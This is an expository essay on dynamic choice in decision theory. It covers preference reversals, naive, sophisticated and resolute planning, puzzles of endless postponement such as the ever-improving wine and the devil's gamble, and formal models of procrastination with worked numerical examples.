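# Endless Postponement in Sequential Choice: Dynamic Inconsistency, Resolute Plans and Timeless Decision Procedures

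## Plans, preferences and dynamic inconsistency

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with choices spread out over time. Its puzzles arise because a person can choose sensibly at every step and still reach an outcome she would never have chosen. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) is a woman who wants to save for a decent retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence first, so she never saves despite always planning to.

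The modern literature goes back to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955). Strotz asked whether a consumer who makes the best spending plan she can for the years ahead will stick to it if she is free to reconsider and everything turns out as she expected. He answered that in general she won't, because the weight she gives to a date depends on how far away it is, and that distance changes as time passes. Later authors found agents who keep putting things off even though their preferences never change. Distinguishing the two cases requires a few definitions.

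### Trees, plans and ways of comparing them

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent will face, in order, with the outcome of each path. Hammond (1976), in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice*, used one with only two choice points. At the first, a man either refuses an addictive drug, which ends the tree, or takes it. If he takes it, he reaches the second, where he either stops while the drug is still harmless or carries on and ruins his health. At the outset, he would prefer taking the drug and stopping to refusing it, and refusing it to carrying on. But he is certain that he will be an addict by the second choice point. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that addiction here means only that he will then prefer carrying on to stopping.

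A plan specifies what to do at every choice point the agent may reach. The potential addict has three plans: refuse, take the drug and stop, or take the drug and carry on. Some decision trees also contain chance points, where chance determines the next branch, and a plan has to cover each possible outcome.

The standard way to compare plans with uncertain outcomes is by expected utility. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. The plan's expected utility is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. A plan with an 80 per cent chance of an outcome worth 50 and a 20 per cent chance of one worth nothing has an expected utility of 40. Dominance is a weaker test that doesn't use probabilities. One plan dominates another when it does at least as well however chance turns out and strictly better in at least one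 case.

Backward induction predicts where an agent will end up. It starts at the last choice points in the tree, works out what the agent will choose there, deletes the branches he will not take, and then repeats this one step earlier. In Hammond's tree, the addict will carry on at the second choice point, so the "stop" branch is deleted. That leaves carrying on or refusing, and at the first choice point he prefers refusing. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) calls the remaining plans, which are the ones he can actually carry out, "achievable plans".

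The last tool is for trees that never end. Suppose an account pays out part of a prize on whichever day its owner closes it: half on day 1, two thirds on day 2, three quarters on day 3, and in general n/(n+1) on day n. The supremum of these payments, the least value that no option exceeds, is the whole prize. The payment gets closer to the whole prize each day but never reaches it, so there is no best day to choose. Backward induction cannot begin, because there is no last choice point.

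### How a preference reverses

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when she prefers a plan at one time and prefers to depart from it later, though nothing unforeseen has happened. The final condition matters. A hiker who turns back because of an unexpected storm has learned something, and her change of plan is no inconsistency. The addict learned nothing between the two choice points that he did not know at the start. Put the other way round, as in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), dynamic consistency requires that the plan which is optimal beforehand remains optimal at every later time. (Hammond later used a much weaker notion of consistency, on which an agent's moves need only fit some plan or other. As Lotito points out, any path through a tree passes that test, so it rules out nothing.)

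Preferences can also reverse without a drug. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an agent who divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she must wait for it. If she can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow, she takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only 110/2, or 55, to her. If she can have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the rewards are worth 100/31 and 110/32, about 3.23 and 3.44, so she prefers to wait for the $110. Her preference reverses as the dates approach. Nine days before the $100 is due, both rewards are worth exactly 10 to her, and after that she prefers the $100.

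This is called hyperbolic discounting because the values trace a hyperbola. Exponential discounting instead multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for each day of delay. The table compares the agent above with an exponential discounter whose daily factor is 0.95.

| Days until the $100 | Hyperbolic: $100 | Hyperbolic: $110 a day later | Exponential: $100 | Exponential: $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
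| 30 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 104.5 |

The exponential discounter prefers the $110 in every row because the ratio of the two rewards' values to her doesn't depend on how far away they are. Let δ be her daily discount factor and let the smaller reward be d days away. The larger reward is worth 110δ^(d+1) to her and the smaller 100δ^d, so the ratio is 1.1δ. If δ is above 10/11 she prefers the larger reward at every distance, and if it is below 10/11 she prefers the smaller one at every distance. An exponential discounter can therefore be very impatient and still be consistent. If she takes the $100 today, she would also have chosen it a month ago. For the hyperbolic discounter the ratio is 1.1(1+d)/(2+d), which does depend on d. It is 0.55 when the smaller reward is available now and rises towards 1.1 as both rewards recede, passing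 1 at nine days. One more day of waiting halves the larger reward's value to her if the wait starts now, but reduces it by only about 3 per cent if the wait starts in a month.

Strotz had proved the general result. In his model, a consumer weights the utility of each future date by a function of its distance from the present, so the weights shift as time passes. A preference tied to the calendar date itself, such as wanting champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, gives him no reason to change his mind as the date approaches. For the old plan to stay optimal as time passes, the weights of all the remaining dates have to change in the same proportion, which happens only with a constant rate of discount. Strotz called this the "harmony case", in which the consumer gives 1957 the same weight relative to 1958 whether he is deciding in 1956 or in 1957.

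Strotz doubted that people's plans are naturally consistent over time. In his view, most people start life overvaluing whatever is close, and parents and social pressure train them out of it, though they sometimes lapse. Later evidence supports at least his claim about overvaluing. The psychiatrist George Ainslie notes that since the 1970s researchers have commonly found subjects who switch to the smaller, sooner reward as the delays to both rewards shorten. In a footnote, Strotz also recognized that the opposite bias was possible. Someone who gives more weight to later dates than to the present would save up for a planned purchase and then postpone it again and again.

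Discounting is only one source of reversals. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, consider an agent who prefers a certain £30 to an 80 per cent chance of £50, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. Suppose she faces a decision tree with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between the certain £30 and the 80 per cent gamble. At the start, she prefers planning to gamble, which gives her a 20 per cent chance of £50 overall (0.25 × 0.8), to planning to take the £30, which gives her a 25 per cent chance of £30. But if she reaches the choice, she takes the £30 because it is now certain.

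This can leave her worse off. Suppose that at the start she could have had a slightly improved version of the 25 per cent chance of £30. She turns it down for the sake of the gamble, fails to gamble, and ends up with the unimproved version. This cannot happen to an agent who maximises expected utility. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, her first comparison is between u(£30) and 0.8u(£50), and her second is between 0.25u(£30) and 0.2u(£50), which is the first with both sides divided by four. Hey and Lotito's agent never changes her tastes in lotteries, but her ranking of the two plans changes once part of the risk has been resolved, which is enough to meet the definition of dynamic inconsistency.

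### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

What does an agent do about a reversal she could see coming? The literature has three main answers.

At each point, a naive chooser follows the plan that looks best at the time, without predicting whether they will keep to it. Strotz called such people "spendthrifts", and later authors often call this myopic choice.

Sophisticated choice means predicting what one will choose later and picking the best option given that prediction. Strotz called this "consistent planning". Hammond extended it from consumption problems to decision trees in general and gave it its present name.

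Resolute choice means carrying out a plan one was right to adopt, even when one's present preferences alone favour departing from it. In the "Connections" chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) presents it as a solution for agents whose way of evaluating options does not fit expected utility.

Hey and Lotito use Hammond's tree to compare naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers. The naive man takes the drug intending to stop, but carries on and gets the outcome he originally ranked last. The sophisticated man foresees that he would carry on, so he refuses the drug and gets his second choice. The resolute man takes the drug and stops, although by then he would rather carry on, and gets the outcome he originally ranked first.

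An addict may not be able to do that, and *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice. Resolute choice also violates separability, the principle that a choice at a point in the tree should depend only on what can still happen from there, because the resolute man's choice at the second point depends on a plan he made at the first. Strotz would have sided with separability, since he thought it irrational to keep obeying a plan just because it used to be the best one. Where it was available, he preferred binding, which changes the tree so that the agent can no longer depart from the plan. A resolute agent leaves the tree unchanged and follows the plan even though he could still depart from it.

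The formal difference between naive and sophisticated agents can be very small. In Evans and colleagues' model, both discount hyperbolically and plan by simulating their own later choices. The naive agent simulates a later self who still measures delays from today. The sophisticated agent simulates one who measures them from the time of the later choice, as the real later self will. So when the $100 is still 30 days away, the naive agent expects to wait for the $110 and the sophisticated agent expects to take the $100, even though both have the same preferences and will face the same temptation on the day.

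### Shifting preferences and the absence of a best plan

Go back to the account that pays n/(n+1) of a prize on day n, and give it an owner who does not mind waiting. She plans to close it on day 10. When day 10 comes she can have 10/11 of the prize now or 11/12 tomorrow, so she waits, and on day 11 she has the same reason to wait again. If she always reasons like this she never closes the account and gets nothing. (The best-known version of the problem involves a bottle of wine that improves every day.)

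The account owner is not dynamically inconsistent, though she looks just like someone whose preferences keep shifting. Shefrin (2025), in a chapter on changing utility functions, gives as an example of dynamic inconsistency the person who puts off until tomorrow what she could do today and keeps procrastinating when tomorrow arrives. That description fits both the account owner and a hyperbolic discounter with a dull task. But on day 1 the account owner preferred closing on day 11 to closing on day 10, and on day 10 she still does. She keeps revising her plan because every plan to close on a particular day was, from the start, worse than some other plan she could have made.

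One can tell the two apart by asking the agent to rank the same pair of plans at different times. The hyperbolic discounter ranks them one way a month ahead and the opposite way on the day, while the account owner's ranking stays the same. A deadline also separates the two cases. If the bank closes every account on day 30, the owner has a best plan, which is to wait until day 30, and she will have no wish to depart from it. The hyperbolic discounter already had only two dates to choose between, and at any given moment, except the one at which she was indifferent, she clearly preferred one of them. Her trouble was that this preference changed over time.

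A person can lack a best option even without an endless series of improvements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Jay, with three job offers. He prefers the stimulating, badly paid job to the middling one, and the middling one to the dull, well-paid one, because in each case the difference in pay is too small to outweigh the more interesting work. But the difference in pay between the stimulating job and the dull one is large enough that he prefers the dull one. Jay's preferences are constant, yet whichever job he settles on, he prefers another, so a deadline would force him to choose without giving him a best option.

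## Waiting forever when later is always better

Most fine wine improves for some years and then goes off, so there is a best year to drink it. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which keeps improving forever, and asked when one should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reprints the puzzle. An immortal owner who doesn't mind waiting can put off drinking the wine forever, just as the account owner put off collecting her prize.

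### Hell, Heaven and a charitable trust

Edward Gracely's 1988 version has higher stakes. As Futility Closet's *The Devil’s Game* (2012) retells it, a Ms C has died and gone to hell, where the devil lets her play one game of chance, once, to win a place in heaven. If she loses, she stays in hell forever. If she plays on day n, her chance of winning is n/(n+1), the same fraction of the prize that the account paid out on that day. After a year her chance is about 0.997268, and waiting one more day would add only about 0.000007. But heaven is infinitely valuable, so even that increase seems to outweigh another day of torment. Gracely objected that it makes no sense to stay in hell forever to improve one's chances of leaving. In a comment on Crooked Timber's *Gambling with the devil* (2003), Jonathan Ichikawa set out the day-by-day argument for waiting and called it surely a bad one, but admitted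 that he couldn't see what was wrong with it.

Unlike the owner of the wine, Ms C suffers another day of torment each time she waits, so her argument depends on the prize being infinite. If escape were worth only a million times as much as avoiding one day of torment, the extra chance of escape would justify waiting another day only until day 999, when she should play. In the variant in Marginal Revolution's *Choice theory and the devil* (2003), the devil tosses a coin once on the first day, twice on the second and so on, and the player goes free if there is at least one head. Her chance on day n is 1 − (1/2)^n. Most of the improvement comes early, so with the same finite prize she should play on day 19.

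*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a case called "Trumped". Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, where he will stay forever unless he accepts God's offer of one day in Hell, then two days in Heaven, then Purgatory for good. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, as he leaves Hell, God offers him another day there in return for two more days in Heaven, which would make four. He accepts again, and the same thing happens every evening.

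If Donald stopped after n deals, he would spend n days in Hell and then 2n days in Heaven, a net gain of n days. But he goes to Heaven only after his last day in Hell. If he accepts every deal, there is no last day, so he spends eternity in Hell, which is far worse than refusing the first deal.

Arntzenius and his co-authors cite a 1995 article by Cliff Landesman for a realistic variant, which Clark (2012) describes in *Paradoxes from A to Z*. A donor puts money into a charitable trust that will give its proceeds, when it ends, to an organisation that fights famine and poverty. The money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do, and the world will last forever. Whatever end date the donor chooses, a later one would help more people, but if the trust never ends, it helps nobody.

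Real trusts need not wait forever, because the value of waiting can eventually stop rising. Clark points out that a fund which keeps outgrowing the problem will one day be large enough to wipe out famine and poverty, and he thinks it would be defensible to stop waiting then, even though a larger fund could do more good. *The Philanthropist's Paradox*, a 2017 forum essay, makes a similar suggestion, provided that the cost of solving the world's problems does not grow faster than the investment. It also notes that if the universe is going to end, further waiting will eventually leave nobody to help.

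The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) gives the general form of the problem. At each time, an agent can either produce some value immediately, in which case nobody will produce any more, or produce nothing and leave a better version of the same choice for the next time. For example, the value available might be one unit at first, then two, and so on. Anyone who always takes the better option will always postpone, so the world ends up with no value. The entry allows for a new agent to take over whenever one dies, so the result doesn't depend on one person's habits or weakness of will.

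### The jump at the limit

Let u(t) be the value of acting at time t. For the wine, u(t+1) is greater than u(t) for every t, so acting one step later is always better than acting now. But never acting is also a plan, and no u(t) gives its value, which is zero for the wine.

For 999 years, an owner who plans to drink the wine in year 1,000 does exactly the same thing as one who plans never to drink it. The later the planned date, the longer the two plans match. In many ordinary problems, plans that match for longer also get closer in value. Here, plans with later dates are worth more and more, even though they increasingly resemble the plan never to drink the wine, which is worth nothing. This jump in value, which mathematicians call a discontinuity, lets an endless series of improvements end in the worst result.

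The same thing can happen within an hour. In another story from Arntzenius and colleagues, a bank gives Donald ten numbered roubles at 12:00 on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered note he has. It repeats the offer at 12:30, 12:45 and so on, making infinitely many offers before 1:00. Each one leaves him nine roubles richer, so after k offers he has 9k. At 1:00 he has none, because he has burned every note at some time before then: note 1 at 12:00, note 2 at 12:30, and so on. Barrett and Arntzenius conclude from a similar story in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* that an agent who takes the greatest profit on each of infinitely many transactions can end up worse off than one who takes the least.

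The table shows why the unlimited riches on offer can't fully explain the endless waiting. For the two versions of the devil's offer, it gives the chance of escape and leaves out the torment of waiting.

| Case | Acting at step n | Gain from one more step | Supremum | Never acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine that gains one unit a year | n | 1 | none | 0 |
| "Trumped", net days of Heaven | n | 1 | none | endless Hell |
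| Devil's offer, Gracely's version | n/(n+1) | 1/((n+1)(n+2)) | 1 | 0 |
| Devil's offer, coin-toss version | 1 − (1/2)^n | (1/2)^(n+1) | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a wine's quality in year t is 1 − (1/2)^t, as in the last row. By year 10 it has reached 0.999 of its upper limit, and all future improvement adds up to less than 0.001. Waiting another year is still better than drinking the wine then, and the same is true in every later year. The limit restricts how much the owner gives up by stopping, but it doesn't give her a best year, and how to pick a year when none is best is itself a problem. Arntzenius and colleagues mention requiring rational agents to have bounded utilities as one way to keep such puzzles out of decision theory, though they would accept this only as a last resort. The requirement wouldn't rule out this case, because the utilities here are already bounded.

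According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Donald's mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. A day in Hell is worth accepting for two days in Heaven if he will get those two days. If he will also accept every later deal, he gets nothing for his day in Hell. They add that the story leaves out facts he needs to choose well, such as whether God will make another offer after a refusal.

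*Deciding and time* (2014) applies this diagnosis to Gracely's puzzle and also considers a player who doesn't know that the offers will go on forever. She can hardly be blamed for ignoring offers she has never heard of, but the paper argues that her case can also be solved within a broadly Bayesian view of rationality, which uses degrees of belief and expected utility. Arntzenius and colleagues did not think their diagnosis of Donald settled the matter, because in their case of Satan's Apple, an agent who does consider her later choices still ends up badly off.

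### The value recursion

Dynamic programming is a mathematical method for solving problems with many successive choices. It assigns to each moment t a value V(t), the most the agent can get from that moment on. When she can only act or wait, the values obey a recursion:

V(t) = max(u(t), V(t+1))

The most she can get at t, V(t), is the larger of u(t), the payoff for acting now, and V(t+1), the most she can get from the next step on. With a deadline at T, V(T) = u(T). Since u is rising, backward induction gives V(t) = u(T) at every earlier time too.

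Without a deadline, one has to look for values that satisfy the equation at every t at once. For the wine whose quality is u(t) = 1 − (1/2)^t, setting V(t) = 1 for every t works, because u(t) is always below 1 and so the larger of u(t) and 1 is 1. In general, the supremum of a rising, bounded u solves the equation. This value is right in one sense, since the owner can get as close to it as she likes by waiting long enough. But if she uses it to decide whether to wait, she compares wine worth less than 1 with a future supposedly worth 1 each year, so she always waits and gets zero.

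The number 1 is one solution, but V(t) = 7 also works, because the larger of u(t) and 7 is always 7. So does any other constant above the supremum. Each year's 7 comes from the next year's 7, and the equation holds even if the owner never receives it. For the wine that gains a whole unit every year, no finite solution exists, because V(t) would have to be at least as large as every later u.

There is a general result behind this. Call a policy conserving if none of its steps reduces the total of what the agent has already collected and what she could still get. Under such a policy, after any number of steps,

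value at the start = amount collected + value still outstanding

Where chance is involved, these amounts are expected values. Under the policy of always waiting, the amount collected is 0 and the value outstanding is 1, whether after one year, ten years or a million. A conserving policy earns the value it preserves only if the outstanding part shrinks to zero over time. Policies that meet this condition are called equalising, and an optimal policy must be both conserving and equalising.

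Drinking in year 10 is equalising, since no value is left to collect afterwards, but it isn't conserving, because the owner gives up about 0.001 when she drinks. Drinking in any other year also gives up something. Always waiting is the only conserving policy, and it isn't equalising, so the problem has no optimal policy.

### When risk ends the waiting

Now suppose the wine is worth t in year t, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the bottle breaks. A plan to drink it in year t has an expected value of t × 0.99^t. Moving the date from t to t+1 multiplies that value by 0.99(t+1)/t, which is above 1 while t is less than 99, equal to 1 when t is 99, and below 1 after that. The best plans are therefore to drink it in year 99 or in year 100, which both have an expected value of about 36.6.

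Stepwise reasoning finds the same answer. In year 50 the owner can have 50 now or a 99 per cent chance of 51, which is worth 50.49, so she waits. In year 98 she compares 98 with 98.01. In year 99 the two options are equal, and in year 100 she compares 100 with 99.99 and drinks. A year's wait always adds one unit to the wine, but the amount she risks losing keeps growing. There is also no jump at the limit. The plan to drink in year 1,000 has an expected value of only about 0.04, and the values of later plans fall towards zero, which is the value of never drinking. (Looking one step ahead isn't reliable in every such problem. If the wine had to go through one bad year before improving further, she would drink it too early.)

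*An optimal stopping paradox*, an online post, considers when an owner should sell a company whose value grows as βt and whose chance of surviving until time t is e^(−αt). Over a short interval dt, waiting adds β dt to the company's value but carries a probability α dt of losing βt. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss until t = 1/α, when she should sell. The post wrongly argues that she faces the same problem at every moment, so if she waits at the start she will wait forever. The problem changes because she has more to lose as the company's value grows.

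That date also maximises βt × e^(−αt), so she would have picked it at the outset. When it arrives, she still has reason to sell, as she planned. The post wrongly treats selling then as irrational, something she could do only by sticking to an old decision.

The post's argument would work for a stake that grows in proportion to its own size. Suppose a player starts with a stake of 1 and can stop before any flip of a fair coin. Heads triples the stake and tails destroys it. With x at stake, one more flip has an expected value of 1.5x, so flipping is worth 50% more than stopping however much she has. A plan to stop after n flips has an expected value of 1.5^n. For ten flips that is about 57.7, which comes from a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 59,049. But if she never stops, her chance of surviving n flips is (1/2)^n, which goes to zero, so she loses everything with probability 1. On average the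 first tails comes on the second flip, so she doesn't put off stopping for long.

Both examples involve a risk of losing everything, but they differ in how growth compares with that risk. If waiting one more step multiplies a stake by m, and the stake survives with probability p, then waiting raises its expected value whenever mp is greater than 1. In the tripling game, mp is always 1.5. For the breakable wine, m is (t+1)/t, which falls towards 1 as the years pass, so even a 1 per cent risk eventually outweighs the growth. If the wine instead gained 2 per cent of its value every year, with the same risk of breakage, mp would stay at about 1.01 and its owner would keep waiting until the bottle broke.

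A ceiling on utility helps the player in the tripling game, though it did not help with the unbreakable wine. Suppose that losing everything has a utility of zero and that the utility of larger stakes approaches some ceiling. Once her stake has a utility above half the ceiling, she should stop, because a half chance of any prize is worth less than what she already has.

### When discounting ends it

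Like the risk of breakage, discounting can create a best time to drink the wine. At the start, an exponential discounter with a yearly factor of δ values a plan to drink in year t at δ^t × u(t). If δ is 0.99 and the wine is worth t in year t, the calculation is the same as before, and the best years are again 99 and 100. For the wine whose quality is 1 − (1/2)^t, the best year is year 6.

Discounting at a constant rate removes the problem whenever δ^t × u(t) shrinks to zero as t grows. Given any plan with a positive value, all plans beyond some date are worth less than it. That leaves finitely many dates to compare, so one of them must be best. Any bounded u meets this condition, and so does one that grows like t or t². The recursion becomes V(t) = max(u(t), δV(t+1)), and a value of 7 next year no longer justifies a value of 7 now, because it is discounted to 7δ.

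The stories about Hell come out differently too. Score a day in hell as 0 and a day in heaven as 1, and give Ms C a daily discount factor of 0.999. An eternity in heaven is now worth only 1,000 to her, and she should take Gracely's gamble on day 31. For Donald, score Hell as −1, Purgatory as 0 and Heaven as 1. Accepting n deals and then leaving is worth

(2δ^n − δ^(3n) − 1)/(1 − δ)

With a daily factor of 0.99, this is highest at 20 deals. Each further deal delays all the days in Heaven he has already earned, and that delay loses him more value than two extra days add. If he took 48 deals or more, he would be worse off than if he had never left Purgatory. As n grows, the total falls towards −100, which is the value of endless Hell at that rate, so the jump disappears.

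For any fixed δ, payoffs can grow fast enough that discounting no longer gives a reason to stop waiting. If a trust grows by 5 per cent a year and the donor values benefits 2 per cent less for each year of delay, waiting a year multiplies the value of her gift by 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.03, and she has the same reason to wait every year. *The Philanthropist’s Paradox* compares the yearly growth of the money with the yearly fall in the moral value of a unit of happiness. A reader commenting on the essay adds that a given sum does less good as the world gets richer, which also counts against waiting. On that reader's rough estimate, the two rates are about equal, so there may be no steady advantage in waiting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids the issue by assuming that its payoffs already include any discount for delay.

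Discounting also doesn't help someone who values later benefits at least as much as earlier ones. The essay's author, for instance, finds it implausible that a unit of happiness should matter less just because it comes next year.

Hyperbolic discounting gives an odder result, because an agent's bias towards the present can end the postponement. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she must wait, and has a wine worth t if she drinks it on day t. On day 0, drinking on day t is worth t/(t+1) to her. This value keeps rising with t, so she has no best plan. On day 1, drinking that day or on any later day is worth exactly 1. On day 2, drinking immediately is worth 2, while waiting until day 3 is worth 1.5 and waiting longer is worth less, so she drinks the wine.

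An agent can also keep waiting because the weight he gives to different people changes over time. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* describes a donor who cares only about people who exist when he makes his decision. In 2017 he sees no value in money spent after everyone then alive has died, so he decides to invest for 50 years, while his money doubles, and then give it away. By 2067 he also cares about the people born since, and the same reasoning favours waiting another 50 years. If he and his executors go on like this, the money goes unspent until the end of the universe, when it can do no good by his 2017 standard. Unlike the owner of the EverBetter wine, who never had a best plan, this donor had one in 2017. He departs from it in 2067 because the people he cares about have changed, which makes him dynamically inconsistent.

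## Putting off a cost when the present counts for more

A person can also put something off day after day even when she has a good plan and every delay makes things worse. In 1991 the economist George Akerlof described doing this with a parcel he had to send. Each day something else seemed more pressing, so he decided to send it the next day. This went on for months, until a friend offered to include the parcel in a larger shipment.

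### Akerlof's parcel

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, reduce the story to three numbers. Sending the parcel takes an effort of c, whichever day he does it. Each day of delay costs him x, because nobody can use the contents in the meantime. And he feels any effort he has to make today b times over, where b is greater than 1. Sending the parcel today therefore feels like bc, while sending it tomorrow feels like c + x. He waits whenever

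(b − 1)c > x

Let c be 10, b be 1.5 and x be 1. Sending the parcel today feels like 15 and sending it tomorrow feels like 11, so he decides on tomorrow. The comparison is the same every day, so without a deadline he never sends it. If he has to send it by day 30, he sends it on day 30 and bears 10 in effort plus 29 for the delay. If he had sent it on day 1, he would have borne only the 10 in effort.

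Unlike the owner of the EverBetter wine, Akerlof can't always find a better date further ahead. On any given day his favourite date is tomorrow, because the day after tomorrow feels like 12 and the day after that like 13. He would rather send the parcel today than in a week's time, which feels like 17. So his bias towards the present explains the endless delay only if he also believes, every day, that he will send the parcel tomorrow.

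Economists usually write this bias as the beta-delta model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces it to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). At time t, the agent values a stream of payoffs u at

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …]

δ is an exponential discount factor, and β is an extra factor below 1 that applies to everything after the present. In the parcel example, δ is 1 and β is 1/b, or two thirds. Under beta-delta preferences, an agent's preference between two dates changes only when the earlier date becomes the present, whereas under hyperbolic discounting it shifts gradually as the dates approach.

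### What a sophisticated agent does with the parcel

Suppose Akerlof had the same bias but predicted his own behaviour correctly. Sending the parcel now feels like 15, and sending it after d days feels like 10 + d, so waiting is worth it only if he will send it within about five days.

With a deadline on day 30, he can work backwards. On days 26 to 29 he would wait for the deadline, since it is less than five days away. On day 25, waiting for the deadline and sending the parcel at once both feel like a cost of 15, so he sends it if he settles ties by acting. Knowing this, he would wait on days 21 to 24 and send it on day 20, and so on back to day 5. So on day 1 he waits for day 5, and the parcel costs him 14 in total instead of the naive agent's 39.

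This is much better, but rather odd. If the deadline were day 31, every sending day would move one day later and he would send the parcel on day 1. Sarver calls a similar on-and-off pattern strange and potentially unrealistic. He points to later work by Carroll and colleagues (2009), who added uncertainty, removed the deadline and found that the agent follows a steady threshold rule instead.

Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, give a formula for the number of days between sending days, which is (b − 1)c/x rounded up to a whole number. They also model how a naive agent could learn to be sophisticated. He faces the same problem repeatedly, and each time he expects to behave later as he did in the previous round.

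In the parcel example, he swings between sending early and waiting as he learns. After one round, he expects that if he doesn't send the parcel now he will leave it until day 30, so he sends it on day 1. He then expects to be prompt in future, so in the next round he feels safe waiting, and he waits until day 25. A round later he sends it on day 1 again, and the round after that he waits until day 20. He needs ten rounds to settle on day 5. The model assumes that he learns what he would have done on every day, including days after he had already sent the parcel.

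Hu and Zhou propose the number of rounds as a measure of how inconsistent an agent's preferences are, but a much stronger bias can reduce that number to zero. If b were 4 in the parcel example, sending the parcel on day 1 would feel like 40 and sending it on day 30 like 39, so even a sophisticated agent would wait for the deadline. The naive agent would then have nothing to learn, so the number of rounds would be zero.

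### When the effort or the reward changes

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) studied tasks whose costs and rewards change over time. In one of Sarver's examples of their model, a student has four weeks to write a term paper. Writing it takes an effort of 3 in the first week, then 5, 8 and 13 in the following weeks, because her time becomes more valuable as the deadline approaches. The reward comes later and is the same whichever week she writes it. Her β is one half.

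| Week | Effort of writing it now | Half of next week's effort | Naive student | Sophisticated student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | waits | waits for week 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | waits | writes it |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | waits | would wait |
| 4 | 13 | none | writes it | would have to write it |

The sophisticated student writes the paper in week 2 because she knows that if she waited, she would put it off again in week 3 and write it in week 4. Half of 13 is 6.5, which is more than 5. A student without present bias would write it in week 1.

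Sometimes a sophisticated agent acts too early. Suppose the reward is 12 in the first period and 18 in the second and third, while the effort is 3, then 8, then 13. Acting in the second period is best, with a net gain of 10. With β at one half, a naive agent waits until the third and gains only 5. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would put the task off in the second period, so she does it in the first and gains 9.

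Sophistication can also make things worse when the reward is immediate and the cost comes later or not at all. Suppose a person can see a film on only one of four weekends, and the films, in order, are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. With β at one half, a naive filmgoer plans to see the last film but gives in on the third weekend, because 8 now beats half of 13. A sophisticated one knows she would give in then, so on the second weekend she would compare 5 with half of 8 and go. She foresees this too, so on the first weekend she compares 3 with half of 5 and sees the worst film.

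O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same bias. Whether acting earlier helps her depends on whether the costs or the rewards are immediate. They measured losses by the agent's long-run utility, which leaves out β. Suppose that no cost or reward is larger than X and that the agent must do the task by the last period. With immediate costs, the sophisticated agent's worst possible loss shrinks to zero as her bias disappears, but the naive agent's can come arbitrarily close to 2X, however weak his bias. With immediate rewards, the two agents' results are reversed.

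A weak bias toward the present can cause a large loss. Suppose a task has a reward of X and takes almost no effort at first. The effort grows each period by a factor slightly less than 1/β, so the naive agent always prefers to wait one more period. Once the effort reaches X, the reward falls in small steps to zero. At the end he puts in effort X and gets no reward.

### Agents who partly know themselves

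Most people probably know that they procrastinate but underestimate how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001) modelled a partly naive agent, who knows that his future selves will be biased towards the present but expects the bias to be weaker than it will be.

Suppose Akerlof's b is really 1.5 but he believes that it will be 1.4 from tomorrow on. With a deadline on day 30, he predicts that he would send the parcel on days 2, 6, 10 and every fourth day after that, if he still had it. The next such day is never more than four days away, and he is willing to wait that long. When each of those days comes, sending the parcel feels like 15 rather than the 14 he predicted, so he waits for the next one. He sends it on day 30, just as a fully naive agent would.

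If he believes that b will be 1.45, his predicted sending days are five days apart and he sends the parcel on day 5, like the sophisticated agent. Sarver proves in general that, for any given task with a deadline, a small enough mistake about one's future bias makes no difference, but that for any mistake, however small, there is some task in which it leads to a very large loss. If the loss from a day's delay were only 0.1 and the deadline were a year away, believing that b would be 1.49 would be enough to make him keep the parcel at home all year.

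Without a deadline, even the smallest mistake can lead to endless delay. Asheim (2008) explains this in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis* with a task that costs 1 when the agent does it and brings a benefit of 5 one period later. With δ at 4/5 and β at 1/2, doing the task now is worth 1 to him, doing it next period is worth 1.2, and doing it the period after that is worth 0.96, so he wants to put it off exactly once.

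Asheim looks for a rule that the agent could follow in every period. A sophisticated agent can't plan to do the task for certain, because then he could safely leave it to his next self. He can't plan never to do it either, because then he would rather do it now. So he does it with probability 1/2 each period, which makes acting and waiting equally good. Now suppose he wrongly believes that his future β will be 3/5. He then expects his later selves to do the task with probability 7/8, so waiting looks strictly better than acting in every period, and he never does the task. Any smaller overestimate of β has the same effect, because acting and waiting are exactly equally good when his belief is correct.

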